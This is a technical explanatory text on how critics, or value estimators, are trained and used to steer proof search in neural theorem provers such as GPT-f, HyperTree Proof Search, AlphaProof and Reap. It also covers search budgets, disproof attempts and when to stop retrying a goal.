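To collect training data, Polu and colleagues ran one search on each of about 25,000 library theorems and kept only the searches that found a proof. The failed searches would have supplied negative examples but no successful tactics. Every goal that a kept search visited but did not prove went into bucket 0. They acknowledge that some of these goals may be provable and that the search did not prioritize them. When several searches proved the same goal, they kept the smallest proof size.

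Dropping the failed searches removes a large source of wrong labels, the provable goals that those searches left unproved. But the critic's examples of failure then all come from side branches of successful searches, so it never trains on a search in which the prover could not prove the starting theorem.

Predicting proof sizes instead of outcomes made little difference to the number of theorems proved. Polu and colleagues tested both critics on held-out theorems from Lean's library and on the 244-problem validation half of miniF2F, a benchmark of problems mostly from mathematics competitions.

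| Version | Library, 1 attempt | Library, 8 attempts | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy, no critic | 46.7% | 57.5% | 28.4% | 33.6% |
| Retrained, outcome critic | 55.6% | 65.9% | 28.3% | 34.7% |
| Retrained, proof-size critic | 56.3% | 66.3% | 28.5% | 35.5% |

The proof-size critic leads in all four columns, but by less than one percentage point in each. On miniF2F, 0.8 points is about two problems. Polu and colleagues averaged over repeated attempts to reduce noise, but this does not remove variation between training runs. The gain over the initial policy on library theorems is much larger, but it also reflects the policy's retraining on newly found proofs. On miniF2F the gain nearly disappears, and Polu and colleagues conclude that a critic trained on library theorems transfers poorly to competition problems.

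### AlphaProof's value output

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for competition mathematics, is a much larger system, with a 3-billion-parameter network that acts as both policy and critic. The policy samples six tactics at a time, and the value output has 64 bins (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, supplementary tables).

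With bins, a network can predict a distribution instead of one number. If half of a group of similar-looking goals take two steps and the other half take 20, a critic with bins can put half of its probability on each number. A critic that outputs a single number and is trained to minimize squared error would predict the average, 11, which is wrong for every goal in the group.

The 64 bins appear to measure remaining steps, although the tables do not define them. According to *DeepMind's latest*, a news report that quotes Hubert, AlphaProof received a reward for each statement it proved or disproved and a penalty for each reasoning step. The tables also list a value penalty of 32 for choices the search has not yet visited, which is reasonable on a scale of steps but would make little sense on a scale from 0 to 1. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser,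 one of AlphaProof's developers, adds that when a tactic leaves several subgoals, the search passes upward the reward of the hardest one. That fits a count of steps better than probabilities, which GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search multiply.

During reinforcement learning, Hubert and colleagues gave the policy's error a weight of 1.0 and the critic's error a weight of 0.001. A critic that spreads its probability evenly over 64 bins has an error of log 64, or about 4.2, so it adds only about 0.004 to the total error that training minimizes. The critic does not necessarily learn a thousand times more slowly, because many common training algorithms rescale the updates to each parameter, which largely cancels a small weight for parameters that only the value output uses. But the policy's error dominates in the layers that the two outputs share, so AlphaProof's critic probably relies on features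 that the network learned for proposing tactics.

Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that it reinforced AlphaProof with each proof the system found and verified. A smaller, open system followed the same pattern, and its developers published more about how its critic learns.

### Reap

*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes Reap, a proof-search program for Lean modelled on AlphaProof. Its network, Reaper-1, has 1.7 billion parameters. One output proposes tactics, and a second estimates how many steps remain in the proof, counting each tactic as one step. When a tactic leaves several subgoals, only the subgoal with the most remaining steps counts, so the induction proof above counts as 3 steps although it contains four tactics. Reap sorts the step counts into 32 bins.

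Wang and colleagues started with a general language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and trained it further on Lean code and mathematical text, then on individual tactics from existing proofs. They followed this with five stages of reinforcement learning on about 25,000 problems from AoPS, an online community for competition mathematics. In each of the first four stages, the prover went through the whole set, and the limit on each search doubled with each stage, from 512 passes to 4,096. In the fifth stage, the prover worked on the problems in small batches, with eight searches per problem and up to 8,192 passes per search.

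After each round of searches, Wang and colleagues kept only the successful proofs that also passed a final check in Lean. Each training example consists of a goal s from such a proof, the tactic a that the proof uses there, and the remaining cost y. The network learns from both at once by reducing

L = λ_P · E[−log π(a | s)] + λ_V · E[−log p(y | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the successful tactic, p(y | s) is the probability the critic gives to the correct bin, and E is the average over the training examples. The weights λ_P and λ_V set the balance between the two tasks. Wang and colleagues weighted the critic's error at 0.3 times the policy's at first and 0.05 times by the end. Both ratios are far above AlphaProof's 0.001, but the comparison is rough because the two systems may scale their errors differently.

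Before reinforcement learning, Reaper-1 solved 152 of the 244 miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts per problem. It solved 191 after the fourth stage and 195, or 79.9%, after the fifth. Another prover with 1.7 billion parameters, Kimina-Prover-RL, solved 76.6% with the same number of attempts. Some larger systems that write whole proofs at once did better, including Pythagoras-Prover, which has 4 billion parameters and solved 86.1%. On PutnamBench, which draws on a harder competition for university students, Reaper-1 solved 21 of 660 problems.

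The critic contributed little to the miniF2F result. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with the critic's prediction fixed at zero for every goal and changed nothing else. The prover still solved 193 problems, and the full system solved those and two more. Even if the critic made no difference, the same version would solve both extra problems half of the time, so this is no evidence that the critic helps to find proofs. On the 193 shared problems, the critic shortened the average proof from 17.4 tactics to 16.5. The component that looks up relevant library theorems mattered more. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with simpler, rule-based versions, the number of solved problems fell to 185 with one and 165 with the other.

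The test is weaker evidence about critics in general, because this critic had little opportunity to help. The full system solved 188 problems with 512 passes per search, and the next 7,680 passes added only seven. On the 151 problems that Reaper-1 could solve both before and after reinforcement learning, the final version's median successful search had a tree of only three nodes, too small for advice about where to search next to help much. Fixing the predictions at zero also left the search with some guidance, because it still penalized each tactic by one unit and so preferred shallow branches. Finally, Wang and colleagues switched the critic off only for the test, so the policy they tested had already learned from searches that the critic guided.

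### Training only on successes

The remaining cost in Reap's training data always comes from a finished proof. A search that fails supplies no examples, and neither do the dead ends of a search that succeeds. For goals that look like x,

Pr(proved in L steps | x) = Pr(proved | x) · Pr(L steps | proved, x)

The proof-size critic of Polu and colleagues learns the left-hand side, grouped into buckets, with the remaining probability in bucket 0. Reap's critic learns only the last factor, which is how long a proof is when the search finds one. It isn't trained on how often the search finds a proof.

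Suppose the search proves 90 of 100 goals of one kind and one of 100 goals of another, and every proof takes four steps. An outcome critic that fits its labels perfectly gives the two kinds scores of 0.9 and 0.01. The proof-size scores differ by the same factor of 90, because the proofs are equally long. A critic trained only on successes predicts four steps for both kinds. More successful proofs would not separate the two kinds, because the training set excludes the 109 failures.

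Before reinforcement learning, Reap's prover solved 19.2% of its training problems in one attempt, and after the fourth stage it solved 45.3%. A single pass over the problems therefore produced no value targets for about four fifths of them at the start, and for more than half after four stages.

The lengths themselves also come out too short. Take a group of similar goals, all of them provable, half with proofs of five steps and half with proofs of 25. If the search finds 80% of the short proofs and 10% of the long ones, the average length of the proofs it finds is

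(0.8 · 5 + 0.1 · 25) / (0.8 + 0.1) = 7.2 steps

The true average is 15. Statisticians call data of this kind truncated, because the cases beyond a limit are missing. A larger search budget reduces the bias by finding more of the long proofs, and Reap's budget grew from stage to stage. During the fifth stage, however, Wang and colleagues began to keep at most two successful proofs per theorem, the ones with the lowest cost. This also lowers the targets, but deliberately, to encourage short proofs.

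A predicted length can still help estimate the chance of success. Long proofs are harder to find, so goals that resemble those with long proofs are probably riskier, as in the simple model where the chance is r^L. The prediction fails on false goals that look easy. For example, the bad opening in the first section produced n + k ≤ n, which closely resembles n ≤ n + k, a statement that one library theorem proves. A critic trained only on provable goals might well predict a one-step proof for n + k ≤ n.

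### Scores for an unprovable goal

The values a critic can output for a goal that has no proof depend on how its training treats unproved goals. The last column of the table assumes that the critic fits its training targets perfectly and that unprovable goals look different from provable ones.

| Critic | Target for a goal left unproved | Score for an unprovable goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, outcome | 0 | 0 |
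| HyperTree Proof Search, soft targets | 0, an average of earlier estimates, or none | Close to 0 only if enough searches below such goals end in definite failures |
| Proof-size buckets | Bucket 0 if the search proved its theorem, otherwise none | 0 |
| Reap, remaining cost | None | Some finite number of steps |

GPT-f and the proof-size critic can both give an unprovable goal the lowest possible score, but a provable goal that the search always fails to prove gets the same score. Reap's critic has no output that means "no proof", because its probabilities over the 32 bins always add up to 1 and its training never links any bin to failure. Its prediction for an unprovable goal depends on which provable goals the network represents similarly. A prediction of three steps is therefore best read as an estimate of the proof's length if the goal is provable.

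There is still a good argument for training only on successes. Every target in Reap's data comes from a proof that Lean has checked. The proof may not be the shortest, but it shows that the goal can be proved in the stated number of steps. The zeros and infinite lengths in the other systems have no such backing. A critic trained only on successes also never learns to dismiss a goal just because earlier versions of the prover failed on it. However, it learns nothing about unprovable subgoals, which would matter little if the policy rarely led to them. Lample and colleagues found that tactics frequently do, so a search has to rank goals unlike any in the critic's training data.

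A second output could supply the missing factor by predicting the chance of a proof separately from its length. Only this output would need examples of failure, which are available for Reap. *Reap Tactic*, frenzymath's documentation for the released software, describes a setting that saves the whole search tree. Some labels for the unproved goals in that tree would still be wrong, but these errors would no longer distort the predicted lengths.

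Without such an output, Reap can identify a dead end only by searching below it. Suppose the critic predicts three more steps for a false goal and for every goal that follows from it. A pass that goes one tactic deeper returns a total of four steps, and one that goes ten tactics deeper returns 13. The average total at the top rises as the search goes deeper without finishing, so the search gradually becomes more likely to try other branches. This corrects the critic's error but uses part of the search budget on the false goal.

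## How the estimates steer a proof search

A critic's score affects a search only through the rule that chooses which goal to expand next. To expand a goal, the search samples tactics from the policy and runs them in the proof assistant. GPT-f keeps all its open goals in one queue and expands the goal at the front. HyperTree Proof Search and Reap start each pass at the theorem and choose a tactic at each goal on the way down. These systems can make different choices from the same estimates, especially when a tactic leaves several subgoals.

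### One queue for all open goals

Before GPT-f had a critic, Polu and Sutskever ordered its queue of goals by the probabilities the policy gave to tactics. Each goal's score was the sum of −log p over the tactics that led to it from the theorem, where p is the probability the policy gave each tactic, and the search expanded the goal with the lowest score first. Two tactics with probability 0.5 each have a combined probability of 0.25, so a goal reached through them waits longer than a goal reached through one tactic with probability 0.3. Every further tactic adds to the score, so the search tends to expand shallow goals before deep ones. The score also doesn't depend on the goal itself, so a false subgoal goes to the front of the queue if the policy gave high probabilities to the tactics that led to it.

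With the critic, the search expands the goal with the highest score

V(g) = ∏ f(g′)

where f is the provability estimate and g′ runs over g and the other subgoals that the same tactic left. Depth no longer counts, so a promising goal 20 tactics down can come before a poor one near the theorem. Polu and Sutskever describe the result as a more focused search.

Multiplying the ratings of the subgoals left by one tactic gives a score that ignores the rest of the proof. For example, a tactic might leave subgoal A, which the critic rates at 0.9, and subgoal B, which it rates at 0.05. Both get a score of 0.045 and go near the back of the queue. If the search later reaches A, a tactic may replace it with a single new subgoal rated at 0.9. This subgoal goes near the front, although proving it is useless without a proof of B. Lample and colleagues add that a search using such a queue can jump between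 partial proofs, expanding a little of each.

### Passing estimates back to the theorem

HyperTree Proof Search scores a partial proof by all the goals it still needs to prove. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which the game-playing program AlphaZero uses to choose moves. In the search tree, a goal is an OR node because one successful tactic is enough to prove it, and the subgoals that a tactic leaves form an AND node because the proof needs all of them.

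Each pass has three steps: selection down from the theorem, expansion of the open goals it reaches, and backup, which multiplies the subgoals' values on the way back up. Selection picks out a whole partial proof, rather than the single line of moves it would follow in a game. Solving all the open goals at the edge of this partial proof would prove the theorem.

The averages that supply the critic's soft training targets also guide selection. For a tactic t at a goal g, the average is

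Q(g, t) = W(g, t) / N(g, t)

where N counts the visits and W adds up the values they returned. Through these averages, an estimate for a goal deep in the tree can change which tactic the next pass selects at the theorem.

Suppose a tactic leaves two subgoals. On the first visit, the critic rates them at 0.6 and 0.5, so the search passes back their product, 0.3. The next visit goes one tactic deeper under each subgoal. One of the new goals is solved at once and the critic rates the other at 0.8, so the value is 0.8 and Q is (0.3 + 0.8)/2, or 0.55. The first estimate stays in the average even though the deeper search has produced a better-informed one. If ten more visits also return 0.8, Q reaches about 0.76. Averaging limits the effect of a single bad estimate, but it also makes Q rise more slowly when later visits return higher values.

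The same bookkeeping works for steps larger than tactics. *IneqAgent* (2026) describes a Lean prover for inequalities that extends partial proofs by whole lemmas and keeps N and W for each partial proof. When an extension fails, the prover passes a reward of zero back to the start.

### Weighing the policy against the critic

Always selecting the tactic with the highest Q would be unwise, because after one visit Q is a single guess. On Metamath and Lean, Lample and colleagues therefore used PUCT, short for "Predictor Upper Confidence bound applied to Trees". At each goal, the search selects the tactic with the highest value of

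Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g, t))

P(t | g) is the policy's prior, the probability it gave the tactic before the search tried it. N(g) is the total number of visits to the goal's tactics, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is large for tactics that have a high prior and few visits. Visiting a tactic increases the denominator and shrinks its bonus, while visits to other tactics increase √N(g) and raise it again. Given enough passes, the search therefore visits every tactic with a positive prior.

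An example shows how influence shifts from the policy to the critic as visits accumulate. Let c be 1, and suppose a goal has two tactics, A and B. The policy gives A a prior of 0.9 and B a prior of 0.1, but the critic's estimates return 0.3 on every pass through A and 0.6 on every pass through B. An untried tactic counts as 0.5. On the first pass, N(g) is zero, so both tactics score 0.5, and we let A win the tie. After that visit, A scores 0.3 + 0.9/2, or 0.75, against 0.6 for B. The search keeps selecting A through the fourth pass because of its prior, and selects it on seven of the first ten. After 100 passes, A has about 28 visits, and after 1,000 it has about 93.

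If the true chances were reversed, the same arithmetic would send most of the search to the wrong tactic. Deeper passes can correct this because they replace the critic's estimate for one goal with estimates for simpler goals below it, and eventually with proofs or failures.

Lample and colleagues also select several partial proofs before running the networks, since networks process goals faster in batches. Each selection temporarily adds visits with no value to the tactics it used, which lowers their scores and steers the next selection toward other tactics. The search removes these visits at backup. On Equations, a related selection rule that also combines the prior with Q did better than PUCT.

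The prior can understate how likely the policy is to propose a step. A tactic's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the policy may have several ways to write the same step, so each version gets only part of the step's probability. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) avoids this problem in its Lean prover by sampling tactics, merging those with equivalent effects, and using each merged tactic's share of the samples as its prior. Reap comes close to the same solution. It divides each tactic's log-probability by 150 before turning it into a weight, so log-probabilities of −3 and −30 give weights of 0.98 and 0.82. It adds the weights of repeated samples of a step, so the step's prior depends mostly on how often the policy proposed it.

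### Starting values for untried tactics

An untried tactic has N = 0, so W/N is undefined. HyperTree Proof Search uses 0.5 in its place until the first visit. This value affects how readily the search switches from a tactic it has started on to an untried one.

Suppose the policy proposes eight tactics with equal priors and c is again 1. If the first visit to one of them returns 0.3, that tactic scores about 0.36 and each of the others 0.63. The search then tries all seven others before coming back to it, provided they also return about 0.3. If the first and later visits return 0.9 instead, the search stays with that tactic for about a dozen more passes before trying another. Four open goals rated 0.8 each have a product of 0.41, so even a fairly promising partial proof can fall below the default.

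A default that is too favourable can be worse. *LEVER* (2026) describes a prover that can look for Lean proofs with few references to results outside their own subject. A proof can have no such references, so zero was the natural estimate for an open goal. With that estimate, every untested goal looked perfect, and drawing a new set of subgoals always seemed better than continuing with an old one, so the search graphs grew huge. A constant estimate of four references, taken from the lower end of the values on calibration problems, replaced the zero. For the same reason, a search can visit a goal too often when a critic overrates it.

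### Multiplying the subgoals' chances

*Nazrin* (2026) credits HyperTree Proof Search with pioneering product rewards for tactics that leave several subgoals. GPT-f had already multiplied its estimates in 2020, but it used the products only to order its queue, whereas HyperTree Proof Search passes them all the way up the tree.

Multiplying the subgoals' chances of success gives the chance that all of them succeed if they succeed or fail independently, which Lample and colleagues assume "for simplicity". Four subgoals with a chance of 0.9 each then have a joint chance of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and twenty have 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

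Subgoals from the same tactic are often related, so multiplying their individual chances of being proved can understate the chance of proving them all. A proof by cases might leave twenty versions of one calculation, and a policy that finds the right tactic for one version will probably find it for the rest. If each version has a 0.9 chance and all twenty succeed or fail together, their joint chance is also 0.9, but the product is about 0.12. The search would then rank this tactic below one that leaves a single subgoal with a chance of 0.3, although the case split is three times as likely to work.

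The separate estimates do not determine the chance that all the subgoals succeed. For four subgoals at 0.9 each, that chance can be anything from 0.6, if no two ever fail together, to 0.9. For twenty, it can be anything from 0 to 0.9. A critic would have to evaluate the subgoals together to narrow these ranges, but the critics in GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search score each one separately.

HyperTree Proof Search reduces the penalty by expanding all the subgoals in a selected partial proof at once. If the first expansion solves 15 of the 20 cases, each of those counts as 1, and the remaining five give a product of 0.59. GPT-f ranks the subgoals before expanding any of them, so the full penalty applies. In both systems, the penalty is largest for steps that leave many subgoals too hard to solve immediately.

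### Counting only the hardest subgoal

Wang and colleagues use the same rule in Reap's search as in its training targets, so an AND node passes up only the value of its hardest unresolved subgoal. Subgoals that need 3, 4 and 20 steps count as 20, not 27. The count drops to 4 as soon as the search proves the 20-step subgoal, and to zero once it has proved all three. Reap still averages the values of OR nodes over visits, so the values of goals higher up change more gradually.

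This rule and multiplication rest on opposite assumptions about how subgoals depend on each other. In the simple model where a proof of L steps succeeds with probability r^L, multiplying the chances of the three subgoals treats them as independent and gives r²⁷. If success on the hardest subgoal guarantees success on the others, the joint chance is r²⁰, which is the highest possible because the search must at least prove the hardest subgoal. Multiplication is therefore too pessimistic about related subgoals, and counting only the hardest is too optimistic about unrelated ones.

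The hardest-subgoal rule also ignores most of the work in a large split. One tactic might leave a single subgoal that needs 25 steps, and another might leave ten that need 20 each. Reap ranks the second tactic higher because 20 is less than 25, even though finishing it takes 200 steps. Twenty would be a fair measure of the time if the search could work on all ten subgoals at once, but not when the number of passes is fixed.

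Which rule works better probably depends on how often a prover's tactics split a goal, and into how many parts. Lample and colleagues found that most tactics leave one or two subgoals, where the rules differ least. The main experiments on HyperTree Proof Search and Reap do not compare the two rules within one prover, and the systems differ in too many other ways for their success rates to show which rule is better.

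### Discounting distance

A count of steps cannot simply replace Q in PUCT. A difference of 90 steps would swamp an exploration bonus that is usually below 1. Reap therefore converts the distance d, the estimated number of remaining steps including the tactic under consideration, into the score

γ^(d − 1)

with a discount γ of 0.99. A tactic that finishes the goal would score 1. With 10 steps remaining the score is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and with 100 it is about 0.37. Shorter routes score higher, and every score lies between 0 and 1.

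Discounting also makes a given error in estimated proof length matter less when the proof is long. The discounted value differs by 0.087 between 10 and 20 steps, but by only 0.013 between 200 and 210. This is sensible, since a critic can hardly distinguish a proof of 200 steps from one of 210. It also means that the critic provides little guidance far from a proof, where the exploration bonus largely determines which tactic is tried.

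Reap's bonus starts out very small. Its exploration constant grows with the number of visits N to a goal, as

c(N) = 0.001 + log((N + 3201) / 3200)

The weight on the exploration bonus is 0.0013 at the start, 0.03 after 100 visits and about 1.3 after 8,192. Hubert and colleagues list the same discount and constants (0.001 and 3200) for AlphaProof. Reap also gives untried tactics a score of 0 instead of 0.5, so their selection depends entirely on the bonus.

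Together these settings make the search persistent. Suppose a goal has one visited tactic with a prior of 0.8 and one unvisited tactic with a prior of 0.2. If the critic's estimate for the visited tactic stays at 10 steps, the search tries the other only after about 640 visits to the goal, so a search with 512 passes would never try it. If the estimate stays at 100 steps, the search tries it after about 340 visits. HyperTree Proof Search would switch much sooner if its estimates were low, because of its default of 0.5.

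### Which subgoal to visit first

HyperTree Proof Search follows every subgoal of a selected tactic. Reap follows only one per pass, so at an AND node it needs a separate rule for choosing the subgoal, and it reverses the score to 1 − γ^(d − 1). The subgoals with 3, 4 and 20 steps remaining now score 0.02, 0.03 and 0.17, so the hardest comes first. Unvisited subgoals start at 1, so each one gets a visit before any gets a second. The exploration bonus still applies, and the search skips proved subgoals.

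The search starts with the hardest subgoal because a single failure makes all the other work on the tactic useless. Suppose an easy subgoal takes 10 passes to attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, while a hard one takes 100 passes and succeeds 20% of the time. If the search abandons the tactic after a failure, starting with the hard subgoal takes 100 + 0.2 · 10 = 102 passes on average, and starting with the easy one takes 10 + 0.95 · 100 = 105. But if the hard subgoal takes 500 passes, starting with it takes 502 on average and starting with the easy one takes 485, because the easy subgoal sometimes fails and the search can then skip the 500-pass attempt.

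A more serious problem arises when an impossible subgoal looks easy. Lample and colleagues say they follow all subgoals for this reason. They compare proof search to a game in which one player chooses tactics and the opponent chooses the hardest subgoal, an approach they attribute to *Holophrasm* (2016), an early neural prover for Metamath. If the opponent overlooks an impossible subgoal, the search can use up its budget on the others. Reap can make this error because its critic cannot mark a goal as unprovable. If the critic predicted three steps for a false subgoal and 20 for a true one, the search would work on the true one first.

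One remedy is to treat uncertainty as a sign of difficulty. Harmonic's prover picks the tactic with the highest optimistic estimate, then the subgoal with the lowest pessimistic estimate. A barely explored subgoal has a wide margin of error, so its pessimistic estimate is low and the prover works on it early. *Aristotle* describes this as targeting the proof's bottleneck. Reap's exploration bonus has a similar effect, though it is weak at first. AlphaProof's settings include a factor of 64 on the prior at AND nodes. If this factor enters the formula as Reap's prior does, it spreads visits more evenly over the subgoals.

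### Subgoals that share an unknown

All of these rules assume that the search can rate and prove each subgoal separately. In Lean this sometimes fails, because a tactic can leave a blank, called a metavariable, for later steps to fill in. *LeanTree* gives the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, which leaves the subgoals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where ?m is the same not-yet-chosen number in both.

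Each subgoal is easy by itself. Setting ?m to 100 proves 2 ≤ ?m, and setting it to 0 proves ?m ≤ 5. A critic could reasonably rate both close to 1, and the product of those ratings would also be close to 1. But the proof needs one number that works for both, and choosing 100 turns the second subgoal into the false statement 100 ≤ 5. The product is wrong here for a different reason than with related case splits. The chance of proving one subgoal depends on how the search proves the other.

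Provers keep subgoals that share a metavariable together in one node, where the policy and the critic receive all of them at once. LeanTree and HyperTree Proof Search detect which subgoals depend on each other and separate the rest. Reap and Harmonic's prover separate the subgoals only if none of them contains a metavariable, which is simpler but can leave an unrelated subgoal grouped with the others. Once a tactic assigns the metavariable, the search can split the node. For example, setting ?m to 3 turns 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5 into 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5, which no longer affect each other.

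In GPT-f's Metamath searches, the policy has to fill in such blanks immediately. To prove 3 + 2 = 5 by transitivity, it must supply a middle term, such as 4 + 1, as part of the tactic. The critic then rates two complete statements, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The policy's task is harder because it must choose the term before any later steps have been worked out, but a bad choice produces a false subgoal that the critic may detect.

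## Deciding how much effort an undecided goal gets

A search rule divides one theorem's compute budget among its subgoals. A prover with thousands of statements to attempt must also set the budget for each statement and decide whether to retry one after a failed search. Another attempt might find the proof, but the same computation might prove several easier statements instead. AlphaProof's training procedure bases these decisions on each statement's record of past attempts, while some newer provers use an estimate of the chance that further work will succeed.

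### Longer searches after every failure

The supplementary tables of Hubert and colleagues list the settings of AlphaProof's "matchmaker", the component that chooses statements and search budgets during reinforcement learning. The first search for a statement has 250 simulations, or passes through the search tree. Each failure multiplies the next budget by 1.17, up to a cap of 16,000. After n failures, the budget is therefore the smaller of 16,000 and

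250 · 1.17ⁿ

The search budget starts at 250 simulations and grows by a factor of 1.17 after each failure, reaching about 1,200 after ten failures and 5,800 after twenty. It is capped at 64 times the starting budget, or 16,000 simulations, which a statement reaches after 27 failures. Those 27 searches use about 100,000 simulations in total, and every later search uses another 16,000.

A repeated search samples new tactics, and the network improves between attempts, so a second search of nearly the same size can succeed where the first failed. Increasing the budget slowly gives a statement more of these chances before its searches become large. Doubling the budget after each failure would reach the cap after only six failures. If a statement needed some fixed number of simulations, though, doubling would use fewer in total, at most four times that number, compared with about eight times for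 a factor of 1.17. At test time, when AlphaProof can continue training on a hard problem, the budget starts at 125 simulations and doubles.

The matchmaker also samples statements by weight, with 1.0 for "interesting" statements, 0.1 for undecided ones, 0.001 for fully proved ones and 0 for disproved ones. Suppose these weights apply to individual statements, and a pool of 1,000 has 100 interesting, 500 undecided, 300 fully proved and 100 disproved statements. The interesting ones then get about two thirds of the attempts and the undecided ones about a third. Each undecided statement comes up a tenth as often as an interesting one, but it never drops out of the pool.

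The tables do not define "interesting". It may refer to statements that AlphaProof proves on some attempts but not others, since the tables list "fully proved" as a separate class. They also list a "trust count" of 8, and another of 12 for proved statements, without explanation. These could be the numbers of attempts the matchmaker requires before it relies on a statement's status, but that is a guess.

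### Attempts to prove the negation

During its main training, AlphaProof tries to prove the negation in about 50% of its attempts on undecided statements. Without these attempts, a false statement would keep using simulations indefinitely. One counterexample reduces the statement's sampling weight to zero.

A disproof gives a negative label that is certain to be correct, unlike a zero assigned after a failed search. If the formal system is consistent, a statement whose negation has a proof has no proof itself, however large the search budget. A disproof is also an ordinary proof of the negation, so a policy can train on its tactics.

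The prover has to negate the whole statement, including its variables and assumptions. The false subgoal n + k ≤ n from the first section covers all natural numbers n and k, so its negation is that n + k > n for some n and k, which k = 1 proves. If the prover negated only the inequality, it would try to prove n + k > n for all n and k, which is also false because k can be 0. Both attempts would then fail, although the original subgoal is easy to refute.

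Other systems divide their effort between proof and disproof differently. *HERMES* (2025) describes a system that uses Lean to check each step of a language model's mathematical reasoning, attempting the goal and its negation in parallel within a limit on the number of samples. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, the model can give up on a direct proof and flag that a disproof is worth trying, and a scheduler then runs one. This reduces wasted disproof attempts on true statements but, unlike a fixed rate of 50%, relies on the model to recognise which statements may be false.

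Failing to find a disproof is only weak evidence that a statement is provable. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open research problems. Its developers ran a slightly improved version of AlphaProof ten times at each of two budgets on 100 statements that were not open problems. None of the runs found a disproof, although a later audit showed that at least four of the statements were unprovable as written. Disproof attempts also fail when the formal system can neither prove nor refute the statement, or when a counterexample is too large or complicated to find within the budget.

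A disproof settles only the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. One definition in *Formal Conjectures* was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number, and those beyond its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition, and any conjecture that such a polynomial exists would have been refutable for a reason unrelated to the mathematics. According to *Formal Conjectures*, automated proofs and disproofs across the collection mostly reveal errors of this kind. These results can still be used to train a critic, because the labels are correct for the statements as written, but they don't tell a mathematician whether the intended conjectures are true.

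### Failures that a larger budget reversed

*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) defines Prov_B(x) as 1 if some proof of x is reachable within B calls to the proof assistant, and 0 otherwise. For a given x, this value can change from 0 to 1 as B grows, but never back. A failed search with budget B does not show that Prov_B(x) is 0, since the search may have missed the right tactics. Published solve rates at different budgets show roughly how many failures a larger budget would fix.

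Hubert and colleagues report AlphaProof's results on formal versions of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They measure computation in time on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. The two largest budgets include test-time reinforcement learning, in which the network keeps training during the proof attempt.

| Budget per problem | Algebra | Combinatorics | Number theory |
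|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 13.5% | 61.3% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 67.9% | 17.6% | 70.3% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 72.6% | 20.3% | 75.7% |

In algebra, two TPU-minutes left 55.2% of the problems unsolved, and the largest budget raised the solve rate by 27.8 points, so at least 50% of the early failures (27.8/55.2) were on provable problems. The same calculation gives at least 60% in number theory and 10% in combinatorics. The largest run solved exactly these shares of the early failures if it also solved everything that the smallest run did, and larger shares if it missed some of those problems. Such misses occurred on geometry problems from the Putnam competition, where the solve rate fell from 39.5% at 12 TPU-hours to 30.0% at 50 TPU-days with test-time training.

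These figures are lower bounds on how many failures were provable. They do not measure what a longer search would achieve with the same network, because test-time training changes the network. The first two rows avoid this problem. Raising the budget 360-fold, from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, reversed at least 37% of the failures in number theory, 15% in algebra and 3% in combinatorics. The combinatorics problems are as provable as the others, since they come from the same contest, so the low figure reflects AlphaProof's weakness in that subject.

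The AlphaProof runs in *Formal Conjectures* used no test-time training either. The average solve rate was 43.1% with 1,000 simulations and 48.7% with 16,000, so 16 times as many simulations reduced failures by about a tenth. Claude Opus 5, a general language model with access to Lean, proved 68 of the same 100 statements, so at least 19 of the roughly 51 that AlphaProof failed to prove with 16,000 simulations were provable.

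Trying again can also help. On six problems posed by Paul Erdős, the prover in *h1* (2026) had an average success rate of 68.75% with one attempt and 79.73% with three. Lean timed out on every attempt at one problem, so that problem counted as zero in both averages. Without it, the rates would be 82.5% and 95.7%. If the prover treated a timeout as evidence against the statement, it would give up on that problem because of how long Lean takes to check a proof.

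### Stopping when the next attempt looks poor value

Each failure is nevertheless some evidence that the next attempt will fail too. Suppose that a prover has a 20% chance per attempt of proving half of its goals and no chance of proving the rest. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

0.2 · 0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 1)

Suppose a goal has a 50% chance of being provable, and each independent attempt has a 20% chance of proving it if it is. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 10% at the start, 4.9% after five failures and 1.9% after ten. If an attempt is worth making only when it has at least a 2% chance of success, the prover should stop after ten failures. Almost a tenth of the goals it abandons at that point are provable.

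Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, apply such a rule to a prover that breaks a theorem into lemmas and tries to prove each one. After at least two failed attempts at a target, the system calculates

τ = q − λ · c

where q is the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds, c is its expected cost and λ sets how much cost matters. If τ is positive, the prover tries again. Otherwise it discards the whole breakdown and starts on a new one. The expected cost is the average length of the earlier attempts in tokens. A simple statistical model estimates q from the number of attempts, how similar the failed proofs are to each other, and how varied Lean's error messages are.

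On 43 problems from PutnamBench, this rule reduced the average computation needed to reach a given solve rate by 28.9%, compared with allowing every target the same number of attempts. At one setting, the fixed limit solved 44.0% of the problems, and the new rule solved 43.6% with 28% less computation. Estimating q from the number of attempts alone saved 13.1%, so the content of the failed proofs accounts for more than half of the gain. When Rögnvaldsson and colleagues gave the system each target's true chance of success, the saving rose to 62.0%. Better estimates could therefore save much more, but the saving shrinks quickly with error. It fell to 28.2% with what they call 5% noise in the true values.

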